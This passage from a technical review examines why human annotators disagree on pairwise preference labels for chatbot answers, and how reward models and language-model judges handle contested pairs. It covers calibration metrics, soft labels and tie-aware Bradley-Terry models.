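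The list also has no entry for careless annotators or for answers that are about equally good. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed and others thought unimportant. A misclick on a pair with one long and one short answer would probably count as a disagreement about length.

The labels were only moderately reliable, with a kappa of about 0.6 for the three authors' agreement on the full set of causes for a pair. The samples were also small. Even if the frequencies draw on all 150 pairs from each dataset, the 38% for length has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

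Annotators' use of ties suggests that near-ties are common. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers and could mark a tie. The researchers left out one annotator who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of disagreements between two of the remaining five, one had marked a tie and the other had picked a side, so most disagreements were about whether the answers differed enough to choose between them. When both picked a side, they usually picked the same one, with an average kappa of 0.68.

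This doesn't contradict the rates Zhang and colleagues found, because their definition of divergence requires votes for both answers. But without a tie button, some of these near-ties would have looked like opposing preferences. The 120 pairs came from only 20 prompts, so the 63% may not hold for other kinds of question.

*Whose Gold?* found that the majority verdicts of experts and crowdworkers differed on about half the pairs, whether the two models being compared were close in overall quality or far apart. If near-ties in answer quality caused most of the disagreement, the two groups should have differed more often when the models were close. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a good model and a poor one can still write equally good answers to an easy question.

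### Which splits survive discussion

Discussion is one way to separate mistakes from differences in taste. If one annotator missed a false claim, another can point it out, but an annotator who likes shorter answers has no mistake to correct.

Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers on their project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where the same trained policy had written both summaries. The researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, where one summary came from a model and the other from a person, and about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed.

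The last figure suggests that many splits are mistakes that people can correct, but the rise from 65% to 95% is not a before-and-after measurement. Stiennon and colleagues do not say which pairs the researchers discussed or how often they had agreed on those pairs beforehand. The researchers also shared a project and instructions, so they could settle a matter of taste by adopting a convention, such as preferring the shorter of two adequate summaries. They would then agree without having learned which summary most readers prefer.

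*Judgment Sieve* (2023) tests deliberation as a way to resolve splits in group judgments. It notes that deliberation's success can depend on whether people know how to argue effectively and whether the group is compatible, so whether a discussion resolves a split may depend on who takes part.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) instead had four annotators review the reasons for labels. For 500 pairs of sentences, they judged whether one sentence follows from the other, explained every label, and then checked their own and each other's explanations. Fewer items had several labels after annotators rejected some of their own, and fewer still when the others' rejections counted too, but some variation remained. In raw labels, mistakes are therefore easy to confuse with real differences, although this task has right answers more often than a choice between two styles of advice does.

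*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests that teams fix disagreements caused by human mistakes or unclear tasks, which it counts as noise, and record those based on personal beliefs and experience, which it counts as signal. Zhang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how many splits would remain after such fixes. If the labels are right, at least 66% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 54% in HelpSteer2 involve neither errors nor underspecified prompts. Annotators would probably still split on many of those pairs after discussing them.

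A better test would have annotators vote on contested pairs, discuss them, and then vote again in private. Voting in private matters because people may go along with a group in public without changing their minds.

### The same annotator, twice

Few studies of language models have asked annotators to judge the same pair twice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reported that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the pairwise preferences used to train summarizers and language models, and the evidence is still limited.

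In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the most direct study of chatbot answers, participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on facts about the participant, and the other did not. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

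We would expect a 68% repeat rate if each person picked their favorite 80% of the time, which corresponds to a within-person margin of about 1.4. The true margin may be somewhat larger, because the study counted a second answer of "about the same" as a change. The researchers chose pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical answers do not explain the inconsistency. But with 75 judgments, the repeat rate is uncertain by at least 10 percentage points in either direction, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance.

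Of the judgments, 32% changed, close to the 31% estimated for hard gambles in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, even though these pairs were not chosen for being hard to judge.

In an older study of machine translation, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked 14 students to compare pairs of English translations of German sentences. The students saw 100 of the pairs twice. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.51 between a student's first and second judgments and was 0.24 between different students.

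Relative to chance, the students disagreed with themselves about two-thirds as much as they disagreed with each other. By Saravanan and colleagues' reasoning, roughly a third of the disagreement between students therefore reflected lasting differences, and the rest came from students who wavered. Wavering may explain more of the disagreement over translations than over chatbot answers, since bilingual readers have fewer reasons to want different things from a translation.

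The disagreement came partly from the students and partly from the pairs. Agreement between students rose to 0.39 when Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five most self-consistent students. It rose to 0.35 when they kept all the students but dropped up to 30% of the pairs, choosing those with the most varied judgments. The students said the hardest pairs to judge were those with two similar or similarly bad translations, which fits the description of a near-tie.

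In the largest study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make repeats harder to recognize. An earlier, smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), used a similar design.

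On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. At 20%, two answers from the same person on the same pair would differ up to about a third of the time. People were least consistent on pairs they found close, as estimated from a model of their other choices, and people who took longer to decide were less consistent. Both results match what random utility models predict for near-ties.

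However, Keswani and colleagues also found that some people changed how they decided, for example by considering fewer features of the patients. A person who votes differently the second time may therefore have changed their mind rather than wavered, and a simple repeat rate does not show which.

People seem to be more consistent when they describe texts than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Annotators may notice the same differences each time but weigh them differently when they have to choose.

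### Votes without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing from such inconsistency that some annotations record no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers, called non-attitudes, vary almost at random when the same person is asked again. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind first.

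Ghafouri and colleagues draw their main evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classify 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences that people constructed on the spot.

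These figures do not show how common either problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and left out repeated answers that received similar scores. They also used the content to decide whether a case was a non-attitude, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from the definition. A person who cannot decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 might still choose consistently between a friendly greeting and a rude one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering the survey questions on which the idea of non-attitudes is based.

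A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of frequency because it includes consistent ratings. People rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, again out of 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator rated one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and the other at 0.

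Random answers can harm a reward model if they do not cancel out, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they do not. The less consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this effect may come from the scale, though. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so keeping the most consistent annotators may also select the strictest ones.

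Asking annotators to vote again would also fail to reveal one of the problems that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would vote the same way again, so their votes would look like those of a divided population. Clearer instructions might remove the split, even though neither annotator had made a mistake or changed their preference.

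### Pairs with two acceptable answers

Even someone who consistently votes for one answer may still find the other acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, work and language. Three people saw each prompt with three answers from different language models. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, so they could accept as many as they liked.

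On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. Individual participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. For a prompt about using the Malay language in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that discussed national identity. A dataset that records one winner per prompt would mark only the first answer as good. On 41% of prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, so choosing a single winner would have been arbitrary.

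The 79% shows that these participants were easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed about which answers were good. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues also chose prompts on which they expected Malaysians to differ, and they describe the study as a demonstration rather than an estimate for the country.

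Acceptability also differs from preference. A person may accept two answers and still strongly prefer one, so two acceptable answers need not be a near-tie. But acceptability affects what a split vote means. Voters can split 50 to 50 on a pair when nearly all of them would be content with either answer, and also on a pair where each answer is unacceptable to half of them. To tell these pairs apart, a team has to ask about each answer separately, as Fang and colleagues do with their two quality thresholds.

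## Tests of existing reward models on contested pairs

An accurate Bradley-Terry model gives a contested pair a predicted probability close to the vote share. The usual measure of calibration is not a reliable check of whether existing reward models do this, because a model can score well on it while being badly wrong on contested pairs.

### Measuring calibration

A reward model is calibrated if people choose an answer 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance, and likewise for every other prediction. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts pairs into groups with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with the share of votes that went the predicted way. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size:

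$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\big|\,\text{vote share}_g - \text{average prediction}_g\,\big|$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of pairs in group $g$ and $n$ is the total number of pairs. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 pairs and one vote per pair. Each prediction is for the answer the model scores higher.

| Group | Pairs | Average prediction | Votes for the model's pick | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
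| Low confidence | 300 | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| Medium confidence | 500 | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| High confidence | 200 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2 percentage points, or 0.032. The medium group adds nothing to it. But suppose the true vote share is 95% on half of that group's pairs and 55% on the other half. The model predicts 75% for all of them, so it is 20 points too low on the clear pairs and 20 points too high on the contested ones. These errors cancel in the group average, but comparing the prediction with the vote share on each pair would reveal them.

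Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, point out two further problems with measuring ECE. If a tester records only the probability the model gave to the actual winner, every prediction above 50% counts as correct, and only a model that is always certain and always right can reach an ECE of zero. They therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order, but a model can then get a perfect ECE by predicting 50% for everything.

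The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the vote (counted as 1 or 0), does not reward this. If the true share is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the model's error, and the second comes from disagreement between voters. In the medium group, the model would score 0.1875 on average, and a model that predicted the true shares would score 0.1475. The Brier score can therefore identify the better model even with one vote per pair, but it does not show how much of the score is avoidable. A second vote on each pair makes it possible to estimate this, because two voters disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, twice the unavoidable part. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, annotators disagreed 28% of the time, so even a perfect model would score about 0.14.

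Testing against majority labels is worse than testing against single votes. Suppose 60% of people prefer A on every pair and the panels are large. Nearly all the majority labels will be A, so a model that correctly predicts 60% will look underconfident by almost 40 percentage points. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate cyberbullying, cites earlier work that calls ECE unsound when annotators disagree, because the majority label is then not a valid reference point. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps ECE but measures it against a label drawn at random from the annotators' votes. It also uses the Brier score and log loss, which compare predictions with the full distribution of votes.

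### Errors that come from small panels

When only a few people vote on each pair, even a perfect model's predictions will often differ from the observed vote shares. If the population is evenly divided on a pair, four people vote on it, and the model predicts 50%, the prediction will miss the observed share by an average of 19 percentage points.

With $m$ votes per pair, chance adds $p(1-p)/m$ to the expected squared error. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the same calculation to show that the expected squared error of a share estimated from $k$ voters is at most $1/(4k)$. That is 0.0625 for four voters and 0.01 for 25.

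A tester can remove this excess by subtracting $s(1-s)/(m-1)$ from each pair's squared error, where $s$ is the observed share and $m$ is the number of votes. With four votes, the correction is 0.083 for a 2-to-2 vote, 0.0625 for a 3-to-1 vote and zero for a unanimous vote. On pairs where the population is evenly split, the correction averages 0.0625, which is the amount that chance adds. The corrected error on a single pair can be negative, so only the average over many pairs is meaningful.

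*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models prompted to estimate what share of people would prefer each answer. The test had 1,000 pairs with ten simulated votes each, cast by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. Probabilities read directly from the model Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.116. Random variation in ten votes can add at most 0.025, so most of the error came from the model's forecasts of the simulated voters. Temperature scaling, which divides all the log odds by one constant, cut the error by more than a quarter, to 0.084, without changing which answer the model favored on any pair.

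*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) assumes that each item has a true label and shows that annotators' mistakes bias the ECE. Collecting more items, averaging the labels or taking a majority vote does not generally remove the bias. For example, if annotators lapse and choose at random 10% of the time, an obvious winner gets only about 95% of the votes. A model that predicts 99.9% for that winner will look overconfident by about 5 points, however many people vote.

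Small panels also distort results when testers use the same votes to find contested pairs and to grade predictions on them. In a 2-to-2 vote, each voter agrees with only one of the other three, or 33%. A coin toss would agree with 50% of the voters, and so would seem to beat humans. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that selection of this general kind, and comparisons with mismatched human baselines, can make language models look better than people at judging contested items. With matched baselines and controls for selection, humans did better overall on all three benchmarks studied. Testers can guard against this problem by selecting pairs with some of the votes and grading predictions with the rest.

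### How majority labels exaggerate preferences

Reward models are overconfident partly because they are usually trained on majority labels. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three voters picks A with probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$, or 65%. A majority of five picks A 68% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels from many such pairs learns a probability of 65% or 68% instead of 60%.

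| True vote share | Majority of three picks A | Majority of five picks A | True margin | Margin learned from three | Margin learned from five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

The model's predictions may be accurate, but they estimate how often a panel's majority would prefer A, not how often individual annotators would. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyze the effect of majority labels in a simple model where all annotators weigh an item's features the same way but make random errors. Training on majority labels recovers the relative weights but inflates their scale, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of voters. Training on every vote recovers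 the right scale and, if the assumed curve is correct, estimates the relative weights more precisely.

Majority labels do have an advantage. Cheng and colleagues find that if annotators follow different curves from the one the model assumes, extra votes keep improving the relative weights when the model trains on majorities, but stop improving them when it trains on all the votes. A team that only needs to rank answers could therefore reasonably prefer majority labels.

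The table also shows that an even split stays at 50% however many people vote, so majority labels alone do not teach a model to be confident about an evenly split pair. They do exaggerate small leads and whatever the model wrongly generalizes from other pairs. This effect does not occur in datasets with one vote per pair, such as most of Stiennon and colleagues' data.

### Standard reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

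Zhang and colleagues tested how standard reward models handle disagreement. They trained separate models on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, all starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version of each model learned from majority labels and another from every individual vote. They then tested each model on 500 held-out pairs.

They sorted the test pairs by how the annotators had voted. In an agreed preference, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. In an agreed tie, most annotators called the answers tied. In a diverging pair, as defined in the previous section, annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had a significant preference. For MultiPref, the table gives the average probability that the Bradley-Terry models assigned to whichever answer they scored higher.

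| Annotators' votes | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% |

Both models were as confident when people disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models make decisive predictions even on contested pairs, and that training on all votes does not fix this.

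A model's favorite always has a predicted probability of at least 50%, so its average confidence can be well above 50% even if the model has no systematic bias. If a model's margins on evenly split pairs had random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, its average confidence would be about 67%, which is enough to account for the 66.3% on agreed ties.

Training on all votes did improve calibration on average. Zhang and colleagues report that the answer preferred by the majority-label model matched individual annotators' votes 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the model trained on all votes. The first model was thus overconfident by about 13 points on pairs without an agreed tie, while the second was within about 2 points. This comparison is rough because the accuracy figures cover the whole test set. The second model is about right on average, but it gives agreed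 and diverging pairs the same 66–67% confidence, so it has the same problem as the medium-confidence group in the invented example. It is probably much too unsure about the agreed pairs, which hides any overconfidence about the contested ones.

The results on HelpSteer2 are less stark for a second type of model, which predicts each answer's helpfulness score from 1 to 5 instead of the outcome of a comparison. When trained on aggregated scores, it predicted a somewhat smaller average gap between the two answers on diverging pairs (1.22 points) than on agreed preferences (1.57), though a larger one than on agreed ties (0.86). But the gap rose to 1.34 on the pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

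Using a larger model did not reduce confidence on ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a publicly available reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed that one response was better, and 76% on pairs where they agreed that the two were tied.

### Detecting divergence from the margin

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin predicts disagreement between people. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

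Suppose a model gives two diverging pairs absolute margins of 0.2 and 1.5, and three agreed pairs absolute margins of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The diverging pair has the smaller margin in four of the six possible comparisons between a diverging pair and an agreed one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

Doubling every margin would not change this result, because the AUROC depends only on the margins' order. Temperature scaling can improve calibration when the margins are all too large, but it preserves their order, so it cannot make them better at identifying contested pairs.

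The standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at detecting pairs with significant preferences on both sides. Such pairs make up 11% of MultiPref, or about 55 of the 500 test pairs, so the standard error is about 0.04 and the scores are consistent with chance. Training on all votes changed these scores little, although it greatly lowered the models' confidence.

### Is the single score to blame?

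A Bradley-Terry model should give a margin of zero both when people agree that two answers are about equally good and when they are evenly split between them. No training can make its margins separate these cases without making its predictions wrong. If Zhang and colleagues had tested whether models could tell diverging pairs from agreed ties, even a perfect model would be expected to have an AUROC near 0.5. Any agreed ties in their comparison group would have lowered the AUROC for the same reason.

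But this limit does not explain the main finding, which is that the models gave diverging pairs much larger margins than agreed ties and about the same margins as agreed preferences. A model with this output format can still give a small margin when 55% of people prefer one answer and a large margin when 95% do.

With four votes per pair, even a perfect model would fall well short of an AUROC of 1. Suppose that half the pairs in a test have a true share of 50% and half have a true share of 90%, and that a pair counts as diverging whenever its four votes are not unanimous. A model that predicted every true share exactly would score only 0.78. If every pair had the same true share, dissent would be due to chance and the best possible AUROC would be 0.5. That case is unlikely here, because models that output distributions, which the next section discusses, did better than chance on the same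 data.

Small panels also affect how confident a reward model should be about diverging pairs. In many of these pairs one answer was clearly ahead, and an answer with a 75% share should have a margin of 1.1 rather than zero. An ideal model would still be less confident about diverging pairs, on average, than about pairs where nobody dissented.

A plausible remaining explanation is that the models respond to how different two answers are. Zhang and colleagues found that many diverging pairs differ in length or format. A model that has learned a modest general preference for long, well-structured answers will predict a large margin when one answer is much longer and better structured. But people who weigh these qualities differently will also disagree most about such a pair. In Thurstone's terms, the average difference and the dispersion grow together, while Bradley-Terry assumes that the dispersion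 is fixed. A flexible enough model could still learn what share of people prefer each answer for each kind of pair, but it would need many votes on pairs with large differences.

### Language models as judges

Developers often have a language model compare two answers instead of using a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used prompt for this, which lets the model declare a tie. The table shows how often the model named a winner.

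| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often on diverging pairs in general, but not on those with strong preferences on both sides. The judge could have answered "tie", so the lack of a suitable output explains its decisiveness less well than it explains a reward model's. However, the judge was prompted to say which answer was better, not to predict how people would vote. Naming the leader of a 3-to-1 vote is not an error, so how often the judge names a winner is weak evidence about its calibration.

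It is more worrying that the judge favored answers that complied with a request over answers that refused. On diverging pairs with one of each, it preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues then examined WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge to score chatbots on real users' requests. They used one of their own models to pick the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always scored the complying answer higher. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge scored that answer lower in five of them.

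Random errors by the judge on contested pairs would largely cancel out over a whole benchmark, but a consistent bias would not. If a developer decided that a chatbot should ask for clarification, the chatbot's score would fall, even if half of all users approved of the policy.

### A test with 25 votes per pair

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more votes per pair. They made ten pairs of answers for each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had 25 people judge each pair. They then compared average human preferences with the score differences from six leading reward models, four language-model judges and 56 other language models. For those 56 models, they used the probability each model assigned to the text as its score.

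Model scores correlated much less with human preferences on pairs that people found similar in quality and on pairs they disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues describe the models as less well calibrated on such answers and suggest this is because training data contains mostly clearer cases.

A reward model's correlation with human preferences can fall on contested pairs even if the model is no less accurate there, because average preferences on these pairs are all close to zero, which leaves little variation to predict. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on all pairs. If true preferences also have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71. In a subset where true preferences have a standard deviation of 0.5, it drops to 0.45, although the errors are no larger. Chance in the votes lowers it further, because a vote share from 25 voters still has a standard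 error of 10 percentage points near an even split.

The same data, with 25 votes on each of 500 pairs, would support a more direct test. One could compare predicted probabilities with vote shares, subtract the error that chance variation in the votes adds, and check whether the remaining error is larger on contested pairs. To avoid selection effects, one could use half of each pair's votes to identify the contested pairs and the other half to grade the predictions.

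### Noisy labels and missing data

Single-score models can become less confident when their training labels conflict. Shen and colleagues showed this in 2024 by swapping the winner and loser in a random fraction of the training pairs, which moved the models' predicted probabilities toward 50%. With 30% of pairs swapped, models of various sizes kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on four datasets.

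Both effects follow from arithmetic. If a fraction $f$ of labels are flipped, an answer's share of the labels changes from $p$ to $f + (1-2f)p$. With $f = 0.3$, a share of 100% becomes 70% and a share of 60% becomes 54%. The more popular answer stays the same, so a model with enough data can still rank the answers, but all the margins shrink.

For a model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was overconfident on the test pairs, and the flipped labels happened to reduce that overconfidence. The lower ECE does not mean that bad labels improve a reward model. As the fraction of flipped labels approaches half, the model predicts about 50% for every pair, which gives a low ECE but makes the model useless.

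Random flips also resemble lapses more than real disagreement. Flipping 30% of labels has the same effect as a 60% lapse rate on every pair. The experiment shows that models respond to the overall level of noise in their labels, but not that they can identify the pairs on which people disagree.

*RewardUQ* tests epistemic uncertainty instead. It compares four ways to estimate how far a reward might move with more data. Three measure the spread among predictions from 20 small scoring networks on top of one language model, from eight lightly modified copies of a model, or from repeated runs of one model with parts randomly switched off. The fourth calculates the uncertainty in the weights of a single scoring layer. All four give each answer a range of plausible rewards. If A's reward is between 0.5 and 1.5 and B's between −0.5 and 0.5, the margin is between 0 and 2, and A's predicted share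 is between 50% and 88%.

For this comparison, the researchers assumed that each answer has one fixed reward and that Bradley-Terry accounts for all the randomness in votes. Disagreement between people therefore widens the ranges only by making the reward harder to estimate. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback and two other datasets and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that records one winner per pair. The ECE was typically below 0.10, and no method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that add a scoring layer to a fixed language model did much better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences.

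We can learn little about contested pairs from these results, because one label per pair is not enough to tell whether a 55% prediction was right for that pair. The test of the ranges is also weak because it penalizes a range only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so a model that always answered "between 0% and 100%" would pass.

*RewardUQ* therefore also scores models on how often they are confident and right or confident and wrong. It counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' reward ranges do not overlap. A model that had learned from thousands of votes that people split evenly on the road-trip summaries would give both nearly the same reward, with narrow, overlapping ranges, and its prediction would count as unconfident. If a model had never seen a similar pair and gave both summaries very wide ranges, its prediction would also count as unconfident.

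## Training experiments: ways to make a reward model express a split

Researchers have tried changing the pairs a reward model trains on, the labels it learns from, and the kind of output it produces. Some of these changes are easy to make. Soft labels, for example, need only the individual votes, which a team may already have. A model that outputs a spread needs other information to fix its units.

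### Which pairs to train on

Gooding and Mansoor asked in 2023 whether contested pairs are worth training on. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from votes on summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. One set had the highest agreement between annotators, one had the lowest, a mixed set had the same range of agreement as the full dataset, and one was random. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The low-agreement set produced the least accurate model, and the mixed set produced the most accurate.

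They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
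| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a model learns about different qualities from data with different levels of agreement. The low-agreement set did worst on every quality, but the other differences are harder to interpret. The random and mixed sets had nearly the same distribution of agreement, yet the correlation for factual consistency was 0.69 for the random set and 0.35 for the mixed set. Such a large gap between similar sets means the individual correlations are probably unreliable.

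Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summarizer. They scored its summaries with ROUGE, a set of measures that count the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. The mixed set again gave the highest scores before the summarizer began to overfit, and the low-agreement set gave the lowest. Training with the high-agreement reward model did not raise two of the three ROUGE measures, although that model had been accurate on the test pairs. Gooding and Mansoor suspect that pairs with an obvious winner teach superficial signs of quality. Nobody rated the summaries, so this is limited evidence about what readers would prefer.

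The poor result for contested pairs is compatible with the theory that a vote estimates the margin most precisely when people are evenly split, because a reward model can fit a set of evenly split pairs perfectly by giving every answer the same score. Such pairs can show that one extra fact is worth about ten extra words, but not whether readers like extra facts. A few clear pairs provide that information, which would explain why a mixture works best.

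### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the vote share $p$ as the training target. For a pair with reward margin $m$, the loss is

$$L = -p\,\ln\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\ln\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ people chose A. If a team trains on every vote separately, the pair contributes $-k\ln\sigma(m) - (n-k)\ln(1-\sigma(m))$, which is exactly $n$ times the soft-label loss with $p = k/n$. When all pairs have the same number of votes, the two methods therefore have the same best solution. Otherwise, training on every vote gives more weight to pairs with more votes. A pair with 22 votes would count eleven times as much as a pair with two.

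The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$, so training adjusts the margin until the predicted share $\sigma(m)$ equals the observed share $p$. A 3-to-1 vote pulls the margin toward 1.10, and a 2-to-2 vote pulls it toward zero. Small panels make these targets noisy but don't bias them, and because the slope is linear in $p$, the errors average out over many similar pairs. Majority labels are biased, because an answer that 60% of people prefer has a 65% chance of winning a three-person vote and a 68% chance of winning a five-person vote.

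Fang and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on Llama models of several sizes. They tested the models on RewardBench, whose pairs mostly have a clear winner, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score on PPE-P is the more useful measure of calibration. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicts 50% for every pair scores 0.25.

| Model size and training data | RewardBench accuracy, soft | RewardBench accuracy, majority | PPE-P Brier score, soft | PPE-P Brier score, majority |
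|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.234 | 0.275 |
| 8 billion, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| 1 billion, MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| 1 billion, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 1 billion, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| 1 billion, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.262 | 0.310 |

Soft labels usually improved calibration. In four of the six rows, the model trained on majority labels still puts most pairs in the right order, but it is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than that of a model that always answers "50%".

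The experiment leaves out the most contested pairs. Fang and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each side and discarded every pair that came out exactly even, so no 2-to-2 vote entered training and no soft label was one half. PersonalLLM also contains no human votes, because its ten "voters" are reward models.

A reward model trained on soft labels still gives each answer a single score, so it can express a split only as a smaller margin between the scores. Fang and colleagues confirmed that soft labels shrink these margins. But the model cannot distinguish two answers that people find almost equally good from two that divide them evenly. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on all votes did not help their models detect pairs on which people's preferences diverged.

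### Adding a tie as an outcome

If annotators can declare a tie, a near-tie and a divided population produce different votes. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that statisticians introduced in 1967 for such data. It has one extra parameter, $\theta$, which is at least 1. In terms of the margin, the probabilities are

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-m}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\theta^2-1}{(1+\theta e^{-m})(1+\theta e^{m})}$$

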